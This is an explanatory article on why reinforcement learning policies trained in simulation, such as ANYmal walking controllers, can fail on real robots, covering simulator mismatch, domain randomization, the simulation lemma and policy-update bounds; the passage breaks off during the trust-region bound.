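# Why reinforcement learning policies trained in simulation can fail in the real world, and whether more training samples help

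## How policies are trained in simulation and what changes at deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its later choices to get higher scores. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, transport, recommendation services and healthcare among its uses. In most of these fields, developers train the program in a simulator, a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, before running it in the real world.

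A policy that scores well in simulation can still behave badly in the real world. The simulator differs from reality, a round of training can make the policy worse, and the world keeps changing after deployment. Whether more training data would help depends on which of these causes is at work and on what the extra data contain.

### A robot learning to walk

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained it to cross slopes, stairs and rough ground at a commanded speed. Their set-up illustrates all the basic terms.

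The state of the robot and its surroundings at any moment includes the speed of every joint, the tilt of the body and the slipperiness of the ground. The robot's observation contains only part of this state: the motion of its body, the direction of gravity, the positions and speeds of its joints, its previous action, the command, and 108 measurements of ground height around it. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps each observation to an action, and it runs 50 times a second. An action is a set of target joint positions, which a simple controller turns into motor torque.

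The policy receives a reward after each action, calculated as a weighted sum of nine terms. The main term is exp(−‖v* − v‖²/0.25), where v* is the commanded horizontal velocity and v is the actual one. It equals 1 when the two velocities match and drops to about 0.37 when they differ by half a metre per second. Other terms penalize high torque, jerky movement and collisions, and one rewards longer steps.

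An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when the robot's body touches the ground, or after 20 seconds. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in an episode, so here it is at most 1,000. The return is the total reward over the episode, and the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

the average over the randomness in starting position, terrain and actions. J_sim is this quantity in the simulator and J_real is the same quantity on the real robot. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards as well. With the factor of 0.99 per step that Rudin and colleagues used, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of an immediate one.

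### The training loop

Training begins with a network that has no useful behaviour. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal in parallel, each for 24 steps under the current policy. Each step of interaction is one training sample, so this gave a batch of 98,304 samples. The policy chooses its actions with some randomness, so copies in similar situations try different actions.

The training algorithm then estimates which actions did better than expected. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. If the rewards after an action, plus the critic's prediction for the resulting situation, exceed the critic's earlier prediction, the action was better than the policy's usual choice. The update changes the policy network's parameters to make such actions more likely and worse ones less likely. Rudin and colleagues used proximal policy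 optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes to these probabilities in a single update because the batch contains only the old policy's behaviour. The copies then take another 24 steps with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

The team stopped training after 1,500 updates, which took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor and used about 147 million simulated samples. A single physical robot would have to walk for 34 days without a break to produce as many.

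A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and any checkpoint could be deployed on the robot. Engineers commonly choose one saved after convergence, when the average training score has levelled off. The score still fluctuates then, because an update doesn't necessarily improve the policy.

Training in simulation saves time and avoids damage to the robot. According to *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), learning complex skills on a physical system takes weeks or months of continuous operation, during which a half-trained controller may move suddenly and chaotically. The simulator in that study ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop computer, and simulated falls don't damage any hardware. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026)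 describes training entirely in simulation, mostly with PPO, as a widely used way to build controllers that let legged robots walk and get up after a fall.

### What changes at deployment

Rudin and colleagues took the policy they had trained in simulation and ran it on the real ANYmal without further training. Its observations now came from physical sensors, and its actions went to physical motors. The ground heights came from a map that the robot built from laser scans. Errors in this map made the robot less robust than in simulation, mainly at high speed, so the team limited the commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second.

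Two quantities describe the loss. The transfer drop is J_sim(π) − J_real(π), a policy's simulated return minus its real return. The sim-to-real gap is the best attainable real return minus the real return of the policy trained in simulation. They can come apart. Suppose the best attainable real return is 95. A policy that scores 90 in simulation and 80 on the robot has a transfer drop of 10 and a sim-to-real gap of 15. A timid policy that scores 40 in both places has no transfer drop at all, and a gap of 55. (Usage varies in the literature: Da and colleagues apply the name "sim-to-real gap" to the transfer drop.)

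Both result from simulator mismatch, which is any difference between the simulator and the real environment in dynamics, sensing, timing or reward. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) lists several dozen sources of mismatch, most of which fall into a few categories.

For robots that walk or grasp, the differences between simulation and reality that matter most are in contact and friction. Real materials deform under pressure, and their friction varies with sliding speed. To save computation, simulators model contact at a few points with simple friction rules. As a result, a gripper that holds an object securely in simulation may let it slip in reality.

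Simulated motors can also behave differently from real ones. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one policy with an idealized motor model, in which the motor delivers any commanded torque at once. On the real ANYmal, the limbs shook violently and the robot fell before completing a step. A policy trained with a hand-built motor model, tuned for more than a week, did no better. The researchers suspected delays that neither model captured properly. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) found such a delay, of 7.5 milliseconds, on ANYmal and on a second four-legged robot, Tytan. This is more than a third of a step for a policy that acts 50 times a second.

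Sensors also add errors. Many simulators add noise of constant size to a perfect measurement, whereas a real depth camera loses data at the edges of objects and its measurements get noisier with distance. Simulated images often lack lens flare and the distortion that a moving camera produces.

The model omits some details of the robot and its surroundings. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to about 20% in the inertia of ANYmal's parts because the design files left out cabling and electronics. Simulated terrain and rooms are also tidier than real ones.

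The reward can also fail to capture what the designers wanted. Rudin and colleagues found that their simulated robots always learned to trot but often dragged a leg or held the body unusually high or low. The researchers had to adjust the reward weights before a policy was suitable for a real robot. More accurate physics would not have fixed the dragging leg, because the problem already appeared in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues also point out that when the simulated reward depends on exact knowledge of every collision, the real robot cannot compute the same reward.

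Finally, the robot itself changes with use. Gears wear, motors heat up, and falling battery voltage reduces the torque available for fast movements. Policies can tolerate some changes to the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues used theirs for more than three months, and the policies kept working even though the robot gained about 2 kilograms of equipment and a drive with a spring three times stiffer during that time.

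How much each of these sources of mismatch matters depends on the robot. *QuadVerse* (2026) groups the remaining differences between simulation and a real four-legged robot, once the simulated masses are correct, into images, contact and motor response. In *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow for humanoids, the main failures during development came from motor modelling, contact, and policies whose commands were too aggressive for real motors to follow.

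Training favours any behaviour that raises simulated reward, including behaviour that earns reward only because the simulator is wrong. This is called simulator exploitation, and it leads policies to rely on the simulator's errors more than they would by chance. Even a small modelling error can matter a great deal if a policy can exploit it.

One of engineers' two standard remedies is domain randomization, which means training in many simulators whose physical or visual parameters are drawn at random, so that the real robot resembles one more variant. Rudin and colleagues drew ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25, added sensor noise and pushed the robots every ten seconds. According to Frey and colleagues, this method produces a compromise behaviour that is not the best one for any particular robot.

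System identification means fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements of the real system. Bjelonic and colleagues hung each robot in the air, swung its legs at rising frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds, and searched for the parameters that made a simulated copy best match the recorded joint movements. They typically fitted about 49 parameters: inertia, damping, friction and a position offset for each of twelve joints, and one overall delay.

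### Four meanings of "more samples"

A claim that a policy needs more samples can mean any of four things, and each addresses a different error.

- More steps in the same simulator. This means running the loop for longer, and it can reduce the shortfall between a policy's simulated return and the best return possible in that simulator. The benefit can be large early on. After 500 updates the ANYmal policy could cross slopes and descend stairs but still had trouble climbing them; after 1,000 the simulated robots had reached the hardest level of every terrain. None of those additional steps contained any information about the real robot's friction or delay.

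- More varied simulators. Here the added samples come from new parameter settings, and they can reduce a policy's dependence on one particular guess about the world. They help only with what the designers thought to vary. A simulator with rigid ground contains no soft ground at any value of friction.

- More data per update. A larger batch reduces the random error in the estimate of which actions did better than expected. Rudin and colleagues observed that small batches give estimates too noisy to learn from, while very large ones fill up with repetitive samples. Their best simulated score came from batches of a million samples, at the cost of a relatively long training time, and they judged 100,000 to 200,000 the better bargain. The origin of the samples mattered too: a batch from a few robots taking many steps each was less informative than an equal one from many robots, because consecutive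 steps resemble each other (though with too few steps per robot, learning broke down). For a fixed total of samples, larger batches also leave room for fewer updates.

- More data from the real world. Only these samples carry information about the mismatch itself. Engineers can use them to fit the simulator's parameters, to train a correction on top of the simulator, or to update the policy directly.

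A small amount of real data can be enough. Hwangbo and colleagues recorded ANYmal's twelve motors for less than four minutes, collecting more than a million samples of joint behaviour, and trained a small network on them to predict torque. Its average error was 0.74 newton-metres, against 3.55 for the idealized motor model. A policy trained in a simulator that included this network walked on the real robot. However, real data describe only the movements made during collection. When the researchers tested the network on movements made by the finished walking policies, its error rose to 0.97. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) also uses real data to correct the simulator, in three forms: adjusted physical constants, a learned correction to the policy's commands, and a learned correction to the torque.

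### What counts as reliable

A policy is reliable if its real-world return stays high across repeated trials, under different conditions and over time, none of which a single good demonstration can establish.

Repeated trials matter because success rates are noisy. *Workhorse* (2026), a study of humanoids that carry objects, compared two simulated robots over 100 episodes each. One completed the task 83% of the time and the other 77%, but the 95% confidence interval for that 6-point difference extends about 11 points either way, so the result does not show which robot is better. Hardware tests are usually much smaller. Hwangbo and colleagues placed ANYmal in nine random fallen positions, and it righted itself every time. If the trials are independent, a robot that fails 28% of the time would still pass all nine in about one of every twenty such tests.

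A policy that seems to work can fail when conditions change. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), policies from three training methods all walked successfully on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, where the methods seemed about equally good. When the researchers laid down a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained with ordinary domain randomization fell on it, regardless of the random seed used in training, while the policies from the paper's own method crossed it.

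Aljalbout and colleagues note that two policies with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. Only one of them may be dangerous, so even a fair success rate is an incomplete measure of a policy. Many projects have weaker evidence. *AGILE*, for example, had no external motion-capture system and judged transfer to hardware by whether the robot stayed stable and finished the task in demonstrations. Mathematical proofs can't yet replace testing either. Frey and colleagues list certifying the safety of legged-robot controllers as an open problem, with formal guarantees well behind what the robots can already do.

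## Mathematical results on simulator error and sample size

Mathematics can establish which part of the sim-to-real gap more samples can remove, although no theorem can yet certify a walking robot. The basic argument needs only the definitions of J_sim and J_real.

### Splitting the gap

Call the policy that training produced π_T, the best possible policy in the simulator π_S, and the best possible policy in the real world π_R. The sim-to-real gap is J_real(π_R) − J_real(π_T). Adding and subtracting simulated returns gives

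gap = [J_real(π_R) − J_sim(π_R)] − [J_sim(π_S) − J_sim(π_R)] + [J_sim(π_S) − J_sim(π_T)] + [J_sim(π_T) − J_real(π_T)].

| Part | Meaning | Effect of more steps in the same simulator |
|---|---|---|
| J_real(π_R) − J_sim(π_R) | How far the simulator understates the best real policy | None |
| J_sim(π_S) − J_sim(π_R), subtracted | Simulated advantage of the best simulated policy over the best real one | None |
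| J_sim(π_S) − J_sim(π_T) | Training shortfall | Shrinks if training works |
| J_sim(π_T) − J_real(π_T) | Transfer drop of the trained policy | Can go either way |

Neither π_R nor π_S depends on how long training lasts, so training cannot change a quantity that involves only those two policies. The transfer drop changes with the trained policy, but simulated samples contain no information about J_real, so they do not systematically reduce the drop, and simulator exploitation increases it.

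More simulated samples can therefore be expected to reduce only the training shortfall. With unlimited training, the shortfall reaches zero and the gap becomes J_real(π_R) − J_real(π_S), which depends only on the simulator and the task. This remaining gap is zero whenever the best policy in simulation is also the best in the real world, even if the simulator's predicted returns are inaccurate.

### A choice between two routes

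Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B. In the simulator, the average return is 10 for A and 8 for B. Route A crosses a polished floor, and the simulator overestimates the grip there. The real robot falls on it and gets a return of 0, while B still returns 8. Each simulated return includes random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A developer simulates n trials of each route and deploys the one with the higher average return.

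The difference between the two averages has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5√(2/n). The developer therefore chooses A with probability Φ(0.283√n), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The expected real return is 8 times the probability of choosing B.

| Simulated trials of each route | Probability of choosing A | Expected simulated return | Expected real return | Expected real return if A really earns 9 |
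|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 9.2 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 92% | 9.8 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 10.0 | 0.02 | 9.0 |

With one trial of each, noise leads the developer to pick B 39% of the time. These choices are mistakes by the simulator's standard, but all of the real return comes from them. More trials make them rarer, so as the number of trials of each rises from 1 to 100, the expected training shortfall falls from 0.78 to 0.005 and the expected transfer drop rises from 6.1 to almost 10.

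Extra simulated samples help when the policy that scores higher in simulation is also better in reality, regardless of the size of the transfer drop. In the last column, only A's real return changes, to 9. The simulator still overstates it, but A is now the better route in both simulation and reality, so more trials help. More trials would also raise the real return if A really earned 3 and B really earned 1, even though both routes would then earn 7 less in reality than in simulation.

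A simulator can rank very different policies correctly but still misrank similar ones. In any reasonable simulator, a robot that stands up scores higher than one that falls over, but which of two fast gaits is better may depend on the exact friction of the floor. If the simulator misranks the gaits, the real return would rise early in training and fall later, while the simulated return rose throughout.

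### The simulation lemma

The standard bound on how much reward a policy can lose because of simulator mismatch is the simulation lemma, which goes back to work published in 1999. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, state it for a simulator and a real world that have the same states, actions, starting state and rewards, with each reward between 0 and 1, but different dynamics. The dynamics give a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. The lemma assumes that the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions is never more than ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With ε = 0.01, if the simulated robot has a 3% probability of slipping on a given step, the real robot's probability is between 2% and 4%.

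Under these assumptions,

J_real(π_S) ≥ J_real(π_R) − 2H²ε.

The proof first compares a single policy's return in the simulator and the real world, working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step only one reward remains, and it is the same in both. One step earlier, the next state comes from slightly different distributions. Since the remaining reward is at most H, this adds at most εH to the difference in return. Each earlier step adds at most another εH, so the total difference over H steps is at most H²ε.

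The proof then applies this result twice. The best real policy scores at most H²ε lower in the simulator than in reality. The best simulated policy scores at least as high in the simulator, and at most H²ε lower in reality than in the simulator. Its real score is therefore at most 2H²ε below that of the best real policy.

For an episode of 50 steps, the largest possible return is 50. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 2 × 2,500 × 0.001 = 5, so the policy loses at most 10% of that maximum. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 50, which is vacuous because no policy could lose more. A more careful count roughly halves these bounds, since a robot that first deviates from the simulation at step 40 can lose only the last ten steps of reward, but the bound still grows with the square of the horizon. ANYmal's training episodes had up to 1,000 steps, and for that horizon the lemma guarantees a loss of 10% or less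 only if ε is at most 0.00005.

The number of simulated samples does not appear in the lemma, because π_S is already the best policy that unlimited simulated training could find. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) extends the bound to imperfectly trained policies, whose real gap is at most the training shortfall plus a mismatch penalty. The paper's theorem gives the penalty as 4H²ε, but its proof yields 2H²ε. With H = 50 and ε = 0.001 again, and a shortfall of 3, the bound is 3 + 5 = 8. Longer training could lower it to 5 at best, whereas a simulator ten times as accurate would lower it to 3.5 with no extra training.

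### Real samples from the wrong places

Real samples might remove the mismatch even if simulated ones can't. A common approach is to take the policy that performed best in simulation, run it on the real system with occasional random actions, and learn from the results. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this approach can require an impractical amount of real data.

The example works like a combination lock. At each step the robot chooses between two actions, and it reaches one decisive state near the end of the episode only if it has chosen action 1 every time. Two possible real worlds differ only in what happens after that state, and that difference determines which policy is best. The policy that is best in simulation always chooses action 2, so it never reaches the state. With 50 steps and purely random choices, the robot reaches it about once in 2⁴⁹ episodes, or roughly 560 trillion.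 At one episode per second, that is about 18 million years.

The formal result holds for any way of using the collected data. Unless the number of real episodes is at least of order 2^H, the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least ε/32. This shows that even a small error can persist through a huge number of real samples if the policy never visits the states that would reveal it. It doesn't prove that mismatch causes large failures, because the lower bound is small. With ε = 0.001 it is about 0.00003, while the simulation lemma allows a loss of up to 5 for a 50-step episode.

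Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that the simulator can help to collect better real data. Developers train exploratory policies to reach as wide a variety of simulated situations as possible, then transfer these rather than only the policy that solves the task. On the real system, each exploratory policy runs up to some step, followed by random actions. A least-squares fit to the real data then estimates the value of each action and yields a new policy. The method compares this policy with the best simulated one in real trials and keeps the better one. In the combination lock, the simulator and reality behave identically until the decisive state, so policies trained to reach it in simulation also reach it in reality.

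The theorem covers environments in which the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of d features of the current state and action. With A possible actions, it requires

ε ≤ λ/(64dHA³),

where λ measures how easily simulated policies can reach the least accessible combination of features. If this holds, a number of real episodes of order d²H¹⁶/η⁸, times a logarithmic factor, is enough to come within η of the best real return with high probability. The target η can be as small as the developers like. Under the simulation lemma, by contrast, the guaranteed loss can't fall below the level that ε sets.

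For long episodes, growth as a power of H is much better than growth as 2^H, but the numbers are still impractical. For H = 50, H¹⁶ is about 1.5 × 10²⁷, which is larger than 2⁵⁰. Ignoring other factors, H¹⁶ is smaller than 2^H only beyond about 108 steps. The accuracy condition is also strict. With 10 features, 4 actions and 50 steps, ε must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. By the simulation lemma, direct transfer from any simulator that meets this condition loses less than 0.4% of the largest possible return, so the theorem is about removing a very small remaining loss. In the same paper's robot-arm trial, exploratory policies helped where direct transfer failed outright, so the condition is very unlikely to have held there.

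The guarantee requires the random actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a case in which an exploratory policy covers every feature of the simulator, but the real world has different features. Without random actions, no amount of real-world data collected with that policy is enough to identify the best policy for the real world, and a loss of at least ε remains.

### Randomizing the simulator

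Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, analysed domain randomization under favourable assumptions. They assumed that one of the M simulators in the randomized family matches the real world exactly, although nobody knows which. They also assumed that simulated data are unlimited and that training finds the policy with the highest average return when each episode uses a simulator drawn uniformly at random. Under these assumptions, more simulated training could not reduce any remaining sim-to-real gap.

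The analysis also assumes that mistakes are reversible, meaning that from any state, some policy can reach any other state within D steps on average. A robot that can damage itself beyond repair violates this assumption. Without the assumption, the gap can be of order H, meaning a fixed fraction of the largest possible return.

Memory is essential to the positive results. For example, suppose a cart on a circular track has two buttons and earns 1 for each forward step. The left button moves it forward in one simulator, and the right button does in the other. A policy based only on the cart's current position can't identify the working button, so it loses about half of the possible return in one of the two worlds. A policy with memory can press the left button once and use the result to choose the correct button from then on, losing at most one step. Chen and colleagues' policy can use the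 entire history of the episode, and recurrent neural networks give practical policies a similar ability. Without memory, a policy has to make the kind of compromise that Frey and colleagues describe in legged robots.

A policy with memory loses less when it can easily tell the simulators apart. Suppose that any two simulators differ by at least a minimum amount in their next-state probabilities for some state and action. The policy can then go to that state, try that action to test which simulator it is in, and behave optimally afterwards. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap in this case grows only with log³H, where H is the episode length. Fickinger and colleagues later tightened this to log H.

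If some simulators are nearly identical, the policy may never learn which one it is in. The bound is then of order

D√(M³H log(MH)).

This rate is still useful because the loss per step falls roughly as 1/√H. But the bound is informative only for very long episodes. With D = 10, M = 10 and the unknown constant set to 1, it drops below the largest possible return after about 1.7 million steps. At 50 steps a second, that takes about nine hours, whereas ANYmal's training episodes lasted 20 seconds.

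Part of the dependence on M comes from averaging. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every simulator. The policy with the best average return then has an average loss of at most C, but all of that loss could occur in one simulator, where the policy would lose up to MC. If that simulator matches the real world, the policy could lose that much in the real world too.

Chen and colleagues show that for any policy, even one with memory, there is a family of M simulators and a choice of real world for which the gap is at least of order √(DMH). The result applies to families of at least 100 simulators and to episodes of at least DM steps, with some further conditions on D and the number of states and actions. The gap arises because the policy has to work out during the episode which world it is in. More training in simulation can't remove it, because the policy has to do this again every time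 it starts in an unknown world.

Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so a practical family of simulators has infinitely many members, and the chance of drawing the real world exactly is zero. The theory therefore requires a smoothness condition, which is that the trained policy must earn nearly the same return in simulators close to the real world. The main term of the bound is also divided by the probability of drawing such a simulator. If the values close enough to the real one occupy a tenth of the range for each of five independent parameters, that probability is 1 in 100,000, and the term becomes 100,000 times larger.

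A wider range of simulators is more likely to include one that matches the real world, but simulators that resemble it then make up a smaller share of the training. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the smoothness condition fails and the gap is of order H, despite unlimited data and dynamics with a simple linear structure.

### Fitting the range to real data

The policy in that analysis uses no real data. Offline domain randomization uses transitions recorded from the real system to choose which simulators to train on. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. The version that Fickinger and colleagues study gives the simulator's parameters a normal distribution, with the mean and spread that make the recorded transitions most probable. The policy then trains on simulators drawn from this distribution.

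As the number of real recordings grows, the mean provably converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero, provided that the true parameters lie within the family and the recordings contain enough information to identify them. In the basic version of this result, large errors become ever less likely. With an extra smoothness condition, convergence happens with probability one.

A better fit tightens the bound on a policy's real-world loss. If the fitted distribution places at least half of its probability on the real world, the policy's loss there is at most twice its average loss over that distribution, instead of M times. But these are limit theorems, and they don't give the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy.

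The content of the recordings also matters. Fickinger and colleagues show that if the recordings don't cover informative states and actions, the fit converges only to a set of parameter values that explain the data equally well. In the procedure Bjelonic and colleagues used on ANYmal, for example, swinging the legs in the air provides data on joint friction, but the recordings would look the same whatever the friction between the feet and the floor. Another hour of swinging would not help estimate the floor friction, but a few seconds of walking might.

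If the real world lies outside the family, the fit converges to the members that match the recordings best. For example, if every simulator in the family has rigid ground, developers can use more recordings to identify the closest approximation of a soft mat more precisely, but the remaining mismatch still adds its penalty to the bound. They have to change the simulator to remove that penalty.

### Simulation optimization bias

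Training uses only a finite number of sampled simulators, which creates an error that more simulated data can reduce. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this error simulation optimization bias. A policy that does best on the sampled simulators does so partly because it suits those particular simulators, so its training score tends to overstate how well it will do on others.

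Let Ĵₙ(π) be a policy's average return over n sampled simulators, and J(π) its average over the whole distribution. The bias is

bₙ = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max J(π),

where each maximum is over all policies and the expectation is over the random choice of simulators. It can't be negative, because choosing a policy after seeing the n simulators gives a training score at least as high as committing to one beforehand.

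The bias never grows as n increases. Leaving out each of n + 1 simulators in turn gives n + 1 groups of n. A policy's average score over all the simulators equals the mean of its average scores over these groups. A single policy can't score higher on average across the groups than policies chosen separately to be best for each group. The expected best score with n + 1 simulators is therefore no higher than with n, while the true optimum stays the same.

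Muratore and colleagues illustrate this bias with a person in a catapult who doesn't know whether it stands on Mars or Venus. The person wants to fly as low as possible on average and can adjust only how far the spring stretches. With 30 randomly sampled planets, the optimizer's predicted height was on average about 0.91 metres below the lowest average height that any setting could achieve. More samples bring the sampled proportions of Mars and Venus closer to the true ones, which shrinks the bias.

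This splits the transfer drop in two. If the simulated score comes from n sampled simulators, the drop equals

[Ĵₙ(π_T) − J(π_T)] + [J(π_T) − J_real(π_T)].

Training on more simulators reduces the amount by which the policy's training score exceeds its average score over the whole distribution of simulators. Training for more steps in the same n simulators doesn't reduce this gap, and may increase it as the policy adapts more closely to those simulators. Neither more simulators nor more steps reduces the difference between the distribution and the real world.

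Muratore and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for when to stop training. Their algorithm trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains several reference policies, each starting from the candidate, on fresh sets. If the references do much better than the candidate on these fresh sets, the candidate probably depends too much on the simulators it was trained on, and the algorithm repeats the process with more simulators. Training stops when an upper confidence limit on the candidate's average disadvantage falls below a chosen threshold. Most of the simulated data goes into this check. With ten reference policies, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one sample in eleven trains the policy that the robot will use.

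The guarantee is approximate and covers only other simulators from the same distribution. The team also tested policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies from randomized training mostly transferred, while those trained on a single model almost always failed. These results are good evidence for randomization on these two machines, but they don't extend the guarantee to a robot with a fault that none of the sampled simulators contains.

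### Applying the bounds to a particular robot

To use the simulation lemma, an engineer first needs a value for ε, the largest mismatch over every state and action, including those the robot will never encounter. A simulator that is wrong only about what happens when a robot lands on its back can have a large ε, even if the deployed robot never falls. The engineer cannot check every case with a finite set of real measurements without making further assumptions.

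Total variation distance is also poorly suited to physical motion. If the simulator and the real robot are both deterministic, and a foot lands one millimetre further forward in reality, the distance between the two outcomes is 1, the largest possible value, because they are different states. Random noise reduces the distance, but the bound can still be too large to be useful. If the landing position varies with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres in both worlds, a one-millimetre shift gives a distance of about 0.04. Over 50 steps, the lemma's bound on the loss is then 200, even though the largest possible return is 50 and the shift might not affect a real robot at all.

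The bound can far exceed the actual loss because it assumes that any departure from the simulated trajectory could forfeit all the remaining reward. The lemma has no term for a policy's ability to recover. A good walking policy, for example, corrects small errors at the next step, so its loss stays far below 2H²ε.

These theorems do not cover several kinds of mismatch. Wagenmaker and colleagues consider only differences in dynamics and leave differences in perception for later work. Chen and colleagues, like Fickinger and colleagues, assume that the policy sees the full state, which ANYmal's policy does not. The theorems also do not cover a wrong reward, such as the one that let ANYmal drag a leg.

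Lower bounds such as the combination lock and the √(DMH) result prove that difficult cases exist, so there can be no general guarantee that direct transfer will come arbitrarily close to the best real return. They don't prove that a given robot is one of those cases. A task may be much easier if small mistakes have small consequences and ordinary behaviour visits all the important states.

The simulation lemma also cannot help engineers choose between two checkpoints. It guarantees that any policy's real return is at least its simulated return minus H²ε. Because H²ε is the same for every policy, ranking policies by this lower bound gives the same order as ranking them by simulated return. In the two-route example, route A would rank first.

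## Mathematical results on when a policy update is an improvement

Further training can make a policy worse, even in the training simulator. Each update relies on data that the old policy collected, but the new policy may visit situations that are rare in those data. Several theorems give a step size small enough to guarantee that an update does not make the policy worse, but the algorithms used in practice take far larger steps. Even an update that is guaranteed to improve the policy in simulation may make it worse on the real system.

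### Advantages and the states a policy visits

The value V_π(s) is the average return that a policy π collects from state s onwards. The advantage A_π(s, a) is the change in that average if the policy takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Most of the theorems use the expected discounted return, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with discount factor γ.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the performance difference lemma, which gives the exact effect of replacing a policy π with another policy π′:

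J(π′) − J(π) = E_π′[A_π(s₁, a₁) + γA_π(s₂, a₂) + γ²A_π(s₃, a₃) + …].

The proof uses the definition of the advantage, which is the expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Adding the advantages along an episode cancels these values in pairs, leaving the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the starting state.

The lemma averages over the states that the new policy visits, but there are no data from the new policy until it runs. Training algorithms therefore average the same advantages over the states in the old policy's data. This average is called the surrogate objective, and it is accurate when both policies visit similar states. *Safe Policy Iteration* points out that similar policies visit similar states.

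Suppose a robot makes up to two decisions. If it sets off slowly, it earns 5 and the episode ends. If it sets off fast, it reaches a bend, where slowing down earns 10 and staying fast causes a fall and earns 0. The policy has one parameter, the probability p of going fast, which applies to both decisions. Its expected return is 5 + 5p − 10p², or 5.4 when p is 0.1.

With p at 0.1, reaching the bend is worth 9, so going fast at the start has an advantage of 9 − 5.4 = 3.6. Going fast at the bend has an advantage of −9. The old policy reaches the bend in one episode in ten, so the surrogate gives the −9 a weight of 0.1. For a policy that always goes fast, the predicted gain is 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7. But that policy reaches the bend every time, so by the lemma the true change is 3.6 − 9 = −5.4, and the return falls to zero.

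| New probability of going fast | Predicted change in return | True change in return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.25 | +0.45 | +0.225 |
| 0.4 | +0.9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| 1.0 | +2.7 | −5.4 |

These predictions use exact advantages, so more episodes from the old policy would not correct them. The prediction error is ten times the square of the change in p, so it is negligible for small steps but outweighs the gain for large ones.

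### Conservative policy iteration

Replacing a policy outright with one that looks better in every state is risky when the critic is imperfect. According to Kakade and Langford, if the critic's values are wrong by at most b, a policy that always takes the action the critic rates highest can lose up to 2γb/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.5% of the range of possible values can cause a loss of up to 99% of that range.

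Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small part of a proposed policy π̂ into the old one:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ̂.

At each step the agent follows the proposed policy with probability α, the mixing rate. Let 𝔸 be the proposed policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let R be the largest possible reward. If 𝔸 is positive, the mixing rate

α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R)

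guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). Here returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and R.

In the two-decision example, mixing in "always go fast" at rate α changes the return by 2.7α − 8.1α². The best rate is one sixth, and any rate above one third makes the policy worse. The general formula gives much smaller rates because it must also hold for tasks where mistakes do far more harm. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the updated policy follows the proposed one about once in 4,000 steps. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

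The full algorithm must also estimate 𝔸 from samples. It stops when the estimate falls below two thirds of a chosen tolerance, and with high probability every update before then is an improvement. For a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem allows up to 7,200 updates. With two actions and 95% confidence over the whole run, the statistical inequality used in the proof requires roughly 360,000 trajectories per update. Halving the tolerance would roughly quadruple the number of trajectories per update.

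The guarantee applies to the average return from a set of restart states, which the developer chooses to cover the environment widely. A simulator can easily restart from any state, which is often impossible on a robot. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update can't always improve both this average and the return from the task's usual starting states.

### The trust-region bound

Policies in the form of neural networks are awkward to mix, because the agent would have to keep every network that went into the mixture. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any change of policy whose actions are partly random. Their bound is

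J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²]α².

L(π′) is the old return plus the change that the surrogate predicts. α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. This ε is unrelated to the simulator mismatch, which is also written ε in the simulation lemma.

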